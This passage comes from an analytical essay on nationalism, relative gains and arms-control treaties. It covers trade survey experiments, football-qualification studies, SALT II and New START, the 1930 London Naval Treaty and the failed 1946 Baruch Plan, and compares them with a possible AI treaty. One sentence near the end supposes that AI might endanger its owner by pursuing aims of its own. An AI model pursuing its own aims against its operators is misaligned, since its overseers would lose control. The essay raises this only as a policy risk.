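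The average combines people with opposite preferences. People who scored high on "social dominance orientation", a liking for hierarchy between groups, preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while low scorers preferred the one that helped both. People who thought that one country's gain in trade is another's loss, about half the sample, also liked the policy better when the partner lost. In Grieco's formula, *k* was positive for some Americans, negative for others and close to zero overall. But neither trait is the same as nationalism, because the social dominance scale does not refer to nations and the belief about trade can be a mistake about economics.

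Respondents also thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs, even though the stated American gain was the same. Some of those who seemed to want foreigners to suffer may therefore have thought they were choosing the better deal for Americans. A treaty could have the same problem if people assume that their own country benefits less when the other side benefits too.

Yeung and Quek pointed out another difficulty in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022). Some people like a policy that destroys foreign jobs because it puts America ahead, but many dislike harming foreigners. The two reactions could cancel out. In August 2018, during the trade war with China, they asked 1,733 Americans recruited online about import limits. They asked half of them about removing the limits, which would benefit both countries, and told some of this half that the trading partner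 would gain much more than the United States.

| Average support for removing import limits, from 0 to 6 | Partner is China | Partner is an unnamed country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries gain | 4.40 | 4.89 |
| Both gain, the partner significantly more | 3.69 | 4.59 |

Naming China lowered support by about half a point before any mention of who would gain more, which resembles the fixed penalty *n* in the worked example. Telling people that China would gain more lowered support by another 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the unnamed country, which suggests a higher *k* for a rival. However, a rough calculation from the published averages gives about a one in ten chance of a gap that large even if people were equally sensitive in both cases. All four averages are also above the midpoint of 3, so even during a trade war, Americans on average leaned towards a deal that would help China significantly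 more than it helped them.

Respondents were not spiteful either. The others considered import limits that would help Americans and hurt the partner. When they learned that the partner's losses would exceed America's gains, support for the limits fell by 0.80 when the partner was unnamed and by 0.57 when it was China.

Yeung and Quek also looked separately at nationalists, identified as those who agreed that people should support their country even when it is wrong. Nationalists reacted especially strongly to news of China's larger gains, but so did hawks and Republicans. Because the three groups overlap, the result does not separate the effect of national feeling from that of a general preference for tough foreign policy.

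A neo-realist could easily explain these results by saying that naming China changes the imagined stakes, since a richer China can buy more weapons and an unnamed country may be harmless. An earlier experiment by Rousseau (2002), which Yeung and Quek describe, is harder to explain this way. He asked students at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, about an agreement that would bring the United States small gains and its partner large ones. People were more willing to accept it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Japan was an American ally, while Russia had the only nuclear arsenal comparable to America's, so fear of attack cannot explain why people were more willing to accept the agreement with Russia than with Japan, though memories of Japan as an economic competitor might.

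Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) found more support for the neo-realists. They gave Americans twelve sets of scenarios that varied who gained more and whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, rich or poor. A sizeable proportion, whom the researchers called "intuitive neorealists", most wanted to restrict trade when the United States was losing ground to a wealthy enemy, the country best able to turn gains into military strength. But "enemy" is also the word most likely to stir up national feeling, so the result fits both theories.

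Some of the dislike of unequal gains may come from a sense of fairness rather than from rivalry. *Fair Play?* (2020) reports a national survey in which Americans rated trade deals as fairest, and liked them best, when both sides made equal concessions and received equal benefits, especially if the benefits matched what each side produced. Their sense of fairness was biased, since they reacted most strongly to deals that left the United States worse off than its partner, but it was not simply a cover for self-interest. Equal terms would satisfy people who object to unfairness, but not those who want their country to stay ahead.

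Most of these studies surveyed only Americans. *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism*, by Steinberg and Tan, found that support for trade in China fell when people learned of American protectionism, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. The drop could reflect wounded pride or a sensible response to an unreliable partner. Either way, measures the United States takes for its own reasons can make cooperation less popular in China.

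### Games across borders and narrow misses at football

Survey respondents give up nothing by answering. In games first reported in 2009, Nancy Buchan and colleagues instead had more than a thousand adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran make decisions about tokens that had value. Each participant had ten tokens to keep or put into shared pots. The experimenters doubled the contents of the local pot and divided them among four people from the same area. They tripled the contents of the world pot and divided them among twelve people from different countries.

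For players who cared only about their own tokens, the game was therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Each token given to the world pot returned only a quarter of a token to the giver, but if all twelve players gave everything to it, each would finish with 30 tokens, compared with 20 if everyone gave everything to the local pots and 10 if everyone kept their tokens.

*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (Buchan and colleagues, 2011) found that people who identified with the world as a whole put more into the world pot, even after the study accounted for how much each participant expected others to give. Identity apparently changes how much people value the shared result as well as how much they trust others to contribute (*p* in the worked example).

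In *Global Social Identity Predicts Cooperation at Local, National, and Global Levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer found that people with a strong global identity cooperated as readily on local and national goals as on global ones. Nothing in these games suggests that citizens would have to give up national loyalty to cooperate abroad, or to think of mankind as Einstein and Russell wanted.

However, the games are weak evidence about how people treat rivals. Global identity was not randomly assigned, and people who say they identify with humanity may simply be more generous. The sums were small, and the foreigners who shared the pot could not use their winnings to threaten the giver.

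World Cup qualification comes closer to an experiment on states. Between 1958 and 2010, most national teams had to qualify by finishing high enough in a group. Bertoli, an American political scientist, compared countries that barely qualified with countries that barely missed out. When one or two points separate two teams, luck largely decides which one qualifies, so their countries should otherwise be alike. The two groups, 142 cases in all, did have similar politics, economies and records of past aggression.

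Bertoli then counted the military disputes each country started, meaning explicit threats, displays or uses of force. The qualifiers became considerably more aggressive during the World Cup year, and a gap of that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Their disputes were also more serious. On a scale from 1 for a threat to 20 for starting a war, the median over the next two years was 15 for the qualifiers and 11 for the others. He found a similar increase in aggression among 78 countries that narrowly made or missed regional championships.

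This is some of the best evidence that national feeling can change what governments do, because qualifying for a football tournament doesn't change the balance of power or anyone's ability to verify a treaty. The effect was larger in countries where football is the favourite sport, as we would expect if emotion is the cause. Countries such as the United States apparently saw no change, according to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017).

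Dartmouth also reports that disputes between countries that played each other at the tournament rose from nine beforehand to 21 afterwards. This comparison is less convincing because it has no matching group of countries that narrowly avoided playing each other.

Bertoli did not measure national feeling directly, so something else about going to a World Cup might explain the effect he found. The effect was also larger in non-democracies, whose rulers have often used sport to build support for aggressive policies, so leaders may have exploited the public's excitement without sharing it. National feeling also does not always produce hostility towards other countries. Bertoli notes that the Ivory Coast's warring parties suspended their civil war after the national team qualified for the 2006 tournament. *Sports nationalism and xenophobia* (2024), a study of German data on how international matches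 affect attitudes to immigrants, describes the wider evidence on the effects of sports nationalism as unclear.

Starting a dispute is also different from refusing a treaty. A government can send a patrol boat into contested waters and sign an arms agreement a few months later.

### What a dove has to pay

In the United States a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so a president who wants one has to persuade opponents, and a reputation as a hawk helps. Suppose senators think a treaty is equally likely to be good or bad for the country. They learn nothing about it when a dovish president who would sign either kind signs it. If a hawk would sign every good treaty but only one bad one in five, senators who see the hawk sign should raise their estimate of the chance that the treaty is good from one half to five in six.

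Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control*, accept that doves have this credibility problem but argue that doves can overcome it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators whom doubtful colleagues trust. Those legislators want something in return, usually more military effort in areas that the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a "ratification premium". On their account, doves need not fail more often than hawks, but they make larger concessions for the same level of support.

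The paper sets out the argument in a formal model and tests it by comparing pairs of major arms control treaties from the Cold War and afterwards. SALT II and New START, which dovish presidents negotiated, illustrate the premium and its limits.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which capped long-range missile launchers and bombers, in June 1979. Carter had approved full development of the MX, a large new missile, less than two weeks earlier, but Senator Henry Jackson, a hawk from his own party, still accused him of appeasement. It was raining heavily when Carter landed in Vienna for the signing, and he reportedly refused an umbrella to avoid looking like Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had bargained with Hitler at Munich.

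Senator Sam Nunn, an influential Democrat on defence, then made higher military spending a condition of his support for SALT II, and in December 1979 Carter proposed increases of about 5% a year after inflation. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never voted on the treaty, though both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986. Supporters may already have been short of two thirds before the invasion, so nobody can say whether the extra spending would have won enough votes.

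Barack Obama also made concessions to senators, and his treaty passed. New START, which he signed with the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who led the bargaining, wanted money to modernise American nuclear weapons and the plants that maintain them. The administration increased its ten-year spending plan for the weapons plants and laboratories to about $85 billion. Obama also assured senators that he would go ahead with missile defences in Europe. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but 13 other Republicans supported it, including both senators from Tennessee, where the government makes uranium parts for warheads.

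| Treaty | President | What hawks received | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon | Support for a new missile submarine and bomber | 88 to 2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | The MX missile and proposed increases in military spending | None |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Little beyond the treaty's loose terms | 95 to 0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | A larger plan for nuclear plants and assurances on missile defence | 71 to 26 |

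The table fits the theory reasonably well, but the treaties were not equivalent. Bush's treaty had no inspections of its own and let both sides keep the warheads they removed from service, so hawks had less to object to. Nixon also had to make concessions, since his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support for the 1972 agreements conditional on new weapons programmes. The size of Obama's concession is uncertain too, because the government would have spent much of the $85 billion without a treaty, and only the extra money counts as a premium.

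The premium is also not a clean measure of national feeling, since some senators probably thought that the country needed the missiles. The difference between what a hawkish and a dovish president would have to concede to get identical terms ratified would point to national feeling or political fear, but it can't be observed directly because hawks and doves don't submit identical treaties.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) ran a series of American survey experiments with invented scenarios, which let them keep the terms of the policy the same. They varied whether a hawk or a dove sought better relations with a foreign enemy. The hawk had an advantage at home. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk proposed it, and they tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The advantage persisted whether the peace effort succeeded or failed. Voters therefore judged the same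 policy differently depending on who proposed it, but as in the example of the two presidents, they may have been making a sensible guess about its quality more than testing the leader's loyalty.

The treaties that researchers can study also make it look as though money can usually solve the problem, because a president who expects the premium to be too high may never start negotiations. In 1999, however, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, even though Bill Clinton had offered safeguards for the American arsenal, including a well-funded programme to maintain warheads without explosions.

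Winning over hawks with weapons can also make an agreement worse than a race. In the worked example, mutual restraint gives each state 3 and a mutual race gives each 1. If each government wins over its hawks with weapons that lower its own payoff by *c* and the other state's by the same amount, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 2*c* to each. If *c* is 0.5, the agreement is worth 2, which is still better than racing. If *c* exceeds 1, both states would do better without the agreement, even if both legislatures are now willing to approve it.

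### The price of the 1930 London Naval Treaty

An ultranationalist shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, in November 1930, after his government had signed the London naval treaty. The Washington treaty of 1922 had already limited Japan to three battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have. The London conference extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the Japanese navy insisted on 70% of American strength.

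The 70% figure had a military basis. Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% stronger than the defending fleet. If Japan had 70% of America's strength, the American fleet would be 43% stronger and its attack should fail. At 60%, the American fleet would be 67% stronger and might win.

Japan's negotiators came close to what the navy wanted. They accepted 60% in heavy cruisers but obtained 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. The Americans also agreed to build their heavy cruisers slowly enough that Japan's real ratio would stay near 70% until the next conference, due in 1935. Hamaguchi wanted to save money and improve relations with Britain and the United States, and his party had just won a large majority in the February election. He accepted the terms over the objections of Admiral Katō Kanji, chief of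 the Naval General Staff.

The dispute then shifted from the number of ships to who had the authority to decide it. The constitution of 1889 gave the emperor "supreme command" of the army and navy, and many officers held that only the military staffs could advise him on it. Hamaguchi's critics argued that the cabinet had violated this right of supreme command by setting the size of the fleet against the staff's advice. The main opposition party took up the charge in parliament because it was politically useful, although as a civilian party it stood to lose if admirals could overrule cabinets.

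Hamaguchi won, and the Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, approved the agreement in October 1930. The navy received a new building programme that included aircraft, which the treaty did not limit. In November, a young ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of the effects the following August. Inukai Tsuyoshi, the opposition leader whose party had attacked the treaty, became prime minister in December 1931, and naval officers murdered him five months later.

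None of this stopped the 1930 treaty, so nationalism does not always prevent agreement, but the case shows how an agreement can become impossible to renew. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the London limits. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of new talks after the other powers refused it equality. The shootings do not fully explain this, because Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and the economic depression had also changed its foreign policy. Still, Japan's departure from the treaties fits poorly with the view that verification is the obstacle. It is also hard to explain as a careful calculation of relative power, because without limits Japan had to race against a country with several times its industrial capacity.

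Hamaguchi's most dangerous opponents were admirals, party leaders looking for an issue to use against him and a few men willing to kill. The voters who had given him his majority in February did not drive him from office, and a national survey in 1930, had anyone taken one, might have found little sign of trouble.

### From public opinion to AI treaties

Polls on AI find considerable support for restraint. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In an autumn 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it.

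Neither result measures willingness to sign a treaty with China. Someone who favours slower development may be imagining rules that bind everyone, or may not have thought about other countries. A better survey would describe the same treaty to every respondent, including its inspections and what the partner could do with a technological lead, and randomly vary only the partner country's name.

In the trade experiments, naming China and saying that it would gain more lowered support for the trade policy by a total of about 1.2 points out of six. An AI treaty might lose a similar amount of support, which would hurt it but not necessarily defeat it if it began with strong support. The loss could well be larger, since people have more reason to worry about a rival's relative gains from a military technology than from imported goods.

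Officials are not a representative sample of the public, but Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens and found that the two groups usually responded in much the same way. Rulers who face no free elections may also be subject to nationalist pressure, since Bertoli's football effect was larger in non-democracies.

Voting rules magnify small effects. New START received 71 of the 97 votes cast and would have failed if seven senators had changed sides. An average penalty of a few percentage points among voters can defeat a treaty if it is concentrated in the states of the senators who decide the outcome.

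On this evidence, domestic fear more often makes an agreement harder to reach than prevents it, at least when leaders try to conclude one. I am less confident that this holds for agreements nobody attempted.

Hawks' support for an AI treaty might also be unusually hard to win with concessions. Carter and Obama could offer hawks missiles and laboratories because their treaties did not restrict either. A president could still offer drones, missile defence or cyber weapons under a treaty that limited the training of the most capable models. But armed forces want AI in all of these, and hawks may accept the offer only if the military can keep developing the systems that the treaty is meant to restrain.

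## Why international control of atomic energy failed in 1946

In 1946 Harry Truman's government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority and eventually giving up its atomic bombs, so he could not win over hawks by promising them more bombs. The talks deadlocked within six months, and people with very different views about why states refuse such agreements can all cite the talks as evidence.

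### From Bohr's warning to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to start negotiations before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and begin talks on international control. In a July memorandum he warned Roosevelt of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how control would work (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the meeting mainly left Roosevelt concerned that Bohr might be a security risk.

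Over the next year, some American officials came to support cooperation with the Soviets. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted the Soviets to liberalise at home in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and proposed that the Soviets not build bombs, while the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use its own bombs. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to bargain with, and turned to cooperation when it did not.

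In December 1945 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in proposing a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it a month later without a dissenting vote. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the Soviets took the initiative in making the Commission accountable on security matters to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

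### Three plans

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to prepare the American position. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, did most of the work, with Oppenheimer as their main author. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. A country with its own uranium mines and enrichment plants could always say they were for peaceful use, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. The report proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority be allowed to run such facilities, so that anyone else operating one would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions.

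The Authority would carry out its own research, including research on weapons, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would come out far ahead. This was a practical answer to the worry about relative gains, which Grieco put into a formula decades later.

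Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb first and settling most questions of control afterwards.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns all uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants; states may run safe ones | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private firms may mine and refine under its supervision | States keep their facilities |
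| Inspection | By the Authority, to supplement its ownership | By the Authority, beginning with a survey of raw materials | A committee studies possible methods |
| Punishment | None specified | Swift and certain penalties, possibly including atomic attack | Each state passes laws to punish violators |
| Veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment | The veto remains |
| Who gives something up first | Both sides disclose facilities in stages; the United States hands over its bombs last | The Soviets reveal their resources; the United States gives up its bombs last | The United States destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking force |

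Under Gromyko's draft, Soviet courts would have had to convict Soviet officials. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that in July he told a private meeting that critics had misread him and that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But because he insisted on keeping the veto, the Soviet Union could have blocked any sanctions against itself.

### What Baruch changed

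Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Once Baruch had pledged in writing to disclose nothing without safeguards and agree to nothing without Congress's consent, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. Baruch picked bankers and a mining engineer for his delegation. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise his policies.

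OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, treats enforcement as the one major change Baruch made to the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report had deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe attach at least as much importance to the survey of Soviet resources. They call it a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the plan after giving up very little.

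Historians attribute the changes to several motives. Baruch wanted to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated, and he wanted to keep private firms in the nuclear industry. He also refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for a report that the government had already published. Some historians think he designed the plan as propaganda. Pride evidently affected the American terms, but some of it was Baruch's pride in authorship, which had little to do with nationalism.

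Baruch's delegation fought hardest over the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all considered it irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told Americans so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he could hardly compromise. The political fear described earlier seems to have constrained him, although he had helped to create the public expectations behind it.

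In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on these proposals. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

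### National feeling in Moscow and Washington

Stalin would not accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), which also describes him as close to getting his own bomb. Either reason would have been enough to refuse. He opposed letting foreign missions into the country, but in November 1946 he approved a proposal by Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, for "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system. The historian David Holloway warns in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the cables between them do not show that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. A Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had complained in October that his country appeared to oppose verification altogether, so the offer may have been meant to correct that impression.

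American attachment to the atomic monopoly is easier to document. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured control through the Security Council. More people supported mutual restraint than an outside authority. Public opinion also helped international control, since domestic pressure led Truman to endorse it in late 1945, before Byrnes had obtained anything in return.

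Support for international control fell in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had tried to obtain atomic secrets. Even scientists became more cautious as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate those at Oak Ridge, where the government enriched uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project and opposed giving up the bomb, may have leaked the spy story. But the Soviets had spied on the project, so Americans had some reason to trust them less.

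Congress was also less rigid than its reputation suggests. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the government from sharing industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. But under the same law, an international agreement approved by Congress or the Senate would override any conflicting part of the Act. A Congress determined to keep the monopoly under all circumstances would be unlikely to have included that clause.

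National feeling may have done more damage by making an arms race look safe. Groves usually predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, and in 1948 he called the contrast between their industry and America's "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". A joke in Washington was that the Soviets could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the government's wartime science, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviets tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Groves did have a technical reason for his confidence, since he believed the United States and its allies could control nearly all of the world's high-grade uranium. He kept this reason secret, so few people could challenge it.

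### Who would go first

Neo-realists can point out that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Washington also had strategic reasons for keeping the bomb. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and American officials saw the bomb as a way to offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe.

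Even two governments that wanted control would have had trouble agreeing on the order of steps. Suppose that full control is worth 3 to each side and a race is worth 1. In the first stage, the Soviets reveal their uranium and plants. If the Americans then walk away, they have both their bombs and the new intelligence, an outcome worth 4 to them and 0 to the Soviets. The Soviets can foresee this and will not begin, although both sides would prefer full control to a race. Gromyko's order would instead expose the United States once it had destroyed its bombs. Either order can work only if the side that can stop halfway would get less than 3 by stopping.

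Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small ones would have helped less than usual, because once the Soviets had revealed where their uranium mines were, they could not have made the locations secret again. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs but kept their engineers and plants, and could probably have built new bombs long before the Soviets built their first. Until they did, they would have faced the Soviet army in Europe without atomic weapons.

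Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. He said Baruch was asking them to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

The neo-realist account is harder to reconcile with how little American leaders knew about their own power. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. Neo-realists can reply that governments act on the balance of power as they perceive it. But they then have to explain those perceptions, which secrecy and Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry did much to shape in this case.

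Zaidi and Dafoe also found that some realists backed international control. By realists they mean officials who put national power first, not followers of Waltz. They name Baruch, and perhaps Truman, as examples. Some wanted to please the public and to be able to blame the Soviets if the talks failed. Others thought Baruch's plan offered as much as the United States could safely concede. They quickly lost interest once the Soviets objected. This is good evidence that people who think in terms of power will support a treaty that favours their side, but we have little reason to think they would have supported one that Stalin could accept.

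### Inspecting a closed country

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, any monitoring thorough enough to work would have been unsafe for the Soviet Union. American military planners knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets for an attack, and the survey that Baruch wanted as a first step would have shown them where the atomic facilities were. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, because several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. Yet weaker monitoring would have left the Americans unsure of Soviet progress, and the 1949 Soviet test did surprise most of their intelligence analysts. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have told Washington enough without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

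In October 1946 the UN Commission's Scientific and Technical Committee found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible. But the committee had set political feasibility aside, and most of its information came from the United States. The Soviet member called the committee's conclusions "hypothetical and conditional".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also relied on the false hope that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, making it useless for bombs without a difficult separation. States could then have run their own power reactors fairly safely. Groves and some scientists called the idea impractical soon after the report came out. Without denaturing, these reactors would have needed much closer monitoring, and the trade-off between detection and exposure would have been worse than the report assumed.

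It was also unclear whether Americans would accept equally intrusive inspections. In a June telegram, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss inspection of all weapons, if it could do so sincerely, but he could not judge from Moscow how the American public would react.

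The problem of verification explains why neither government could accept the other's terms, but it does less to explain Stalin's decision to build the bomb, which he made before anyone had offered him terms.

### An authority the Soviets expected to lose control of

Skobel'tsyn thought that an international control body would "in reality" probably be American. The December vote supported his view, since only the Soviet Union and Poland did not side with the United States. Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. With the same governments voting and no veto, the Soviet Union could not have blocked a penalty it considered unjust.

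The Soviet objection to a biased authority resembles the argument that sovereignty shelters weaker states from rules written by stronger ones, although the Soviet Union was not a small country. Rabkin's argument about officials whom voters can remove does not support Stalin's position, because Soviet citizens could not remove him. Inspection and openness might also have weakened his hold on power. Readers can take the objection seriously without thinking that Stalin was defending self-government.

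Negotiators could have compromised by keeping the veto in the Security Council and writing into the treaty that any member could respond to a serious violation on its own. If Baruch's critics were right, the United States would have lost almost nothing. But the United States and the Soviet Union would still have disagreed about ownership, inspection and the order of disarmament, so the veto was probably not what prevented an agreement.

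American sovereignty was at stake too. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have transferred Oak Ridge and the plutonium plant at Hanford to an international body, and Truman's government adopted much of the plan as its official position. So a country could propose ceding some of its sovereignty, at least when it would give up its weapons last and could back out before then.

### What one failure can show

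Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Better policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945, the two powers were equal in both atomic and conventional strength, leaders cared far more about the distant future, or the Soviet Union was willing to settle for junior status. Accepting junior status would have meant giving up both national rank and national power, and it is unclear from the record which Stalin would have found harder to give up.

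If several causes were each enough to prevent an agreement in 1946, the failure to reach one does not show which mattered most, or that any of them was unimportant. The failure is equally consistent with Stalin acting out of pride and with him acting out of fear.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the episode as a single observation and recommend studying the decisions within it instead of relying on how it ended. The spy scare reduced American support for international control within weeks, when the number of bombs had barely changed, so fear and suspicion had an effect separate from the size of the arsenal. Domestic politics also made the American terms harsher, through Baruch's appointment. But neither event explains the Soviet bomb programme, which was already under way.

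They also warn that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. This could bias the comparison between explanations. Historians can follow American quarrels over vanity, Congress and newspaper leaks almost week by week, while Soviet policy can look like one man's calculation because fewer records of disagreement are available.

### A danger left to later generations

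In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall builds on Sears's theory and gives another reason why governments adopted and kept the bomb. At first, leaders also disagreed about the danger. Truman was only half persuaded that it called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons, which made them hard to give up. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when its harms are least understood.

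Rendall also considers who bears the risk of nuclear deterrence. Many people believe that deterrence makes major wars rarer, but that the destruction would be far greater if it failed. In earlier work Rendall called it a "front-loaded good", because people alive now get most of the benefit and later generations bear much of the expected harm. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over *t* years would be 1 − 0.995^*t*, or about 5% over a decade, 39% over a century and 92% over 500 years. A leader who thinks only about the next ten years may find a 5% risk tolerable, and each later leader may reason the same way.

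If Rendall is right, the men who had to approve the 1946 plans may not have seen them as welfare-improving. In the worked example, a leader who ignores distant risks will rate a mutual race well above 1, and if he rates it above 3 he will prefer it to mutual restraint, even if he is not nationalistic and does not fear cheating. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most American policymakers were looking no more than about a decade ahead, and that Stalin did not appear to fear either the bomb's effects or an arms race. The public and many scientists did see the danger in 1945 and 1946, so the main difficulty for this account is explaining why their alarm had so little effect on the few people who made the decisions.

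### How far the case applies to AI

Some differences between atomic energy and AI make agreement harder now. In 1946 governments owned the nuclear industry, which had few civilian customers, so handing it to an international authority would have disrupted little. Private companies build most AI and already earn money from it in many fields. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A country that leads in AI therefore has more reason to keep extending its lead, and its rival has more reason to worry.

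Monitoring may be harder for AI too. Countries can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and nuclear supply chains are easier to control without disrupting other industries. Even so, the planners of 1946 misjudged their main bottleneck, uranium. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it than experts had expected, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes that this made control of the mines unworkable. An AI treaty that relied on the scarcity of advanced chips could fail in the same way if chips became easier to make.

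Other differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did and had less sharply opposed interests. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, so a deal required it to disarm and the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it had not yet built. The United States and China both have advanced AI, which should make it easier to design steps they could take together, though the American lead would still complicate the bargaining.

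AI may also endanger its owner in a way the bomb did not, by pursuing aims of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents with AI to be harder to prevent because it is a complex, adaptive system. A government that believed this would have reason to limit its own programme even if it expected to win the race. But the leaders of 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and still disagreed about how much difference the bomb made. The risk of losing control of AI is more theoretical, and governments may have to decide how to respond before they have seen anything comparable.

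## When states have accepted arms inspections and when they have refused

Andrei Gromyko rejected Baruch's proposal for inspectors in 1946, and for most of the next 42 years the Soviet government called inspection a cover for spying. In July 1988, when Gromyko was head of state, American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a town near the Urals, to watch the gate of a missile factory. The United States, for its part, has turned down two inspection schemes that it had helped to negotiate. If national feeling explains these reversals, it should have fallen before a government accepted inspectors and risen before a government refused them.

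### Three inspections or seven

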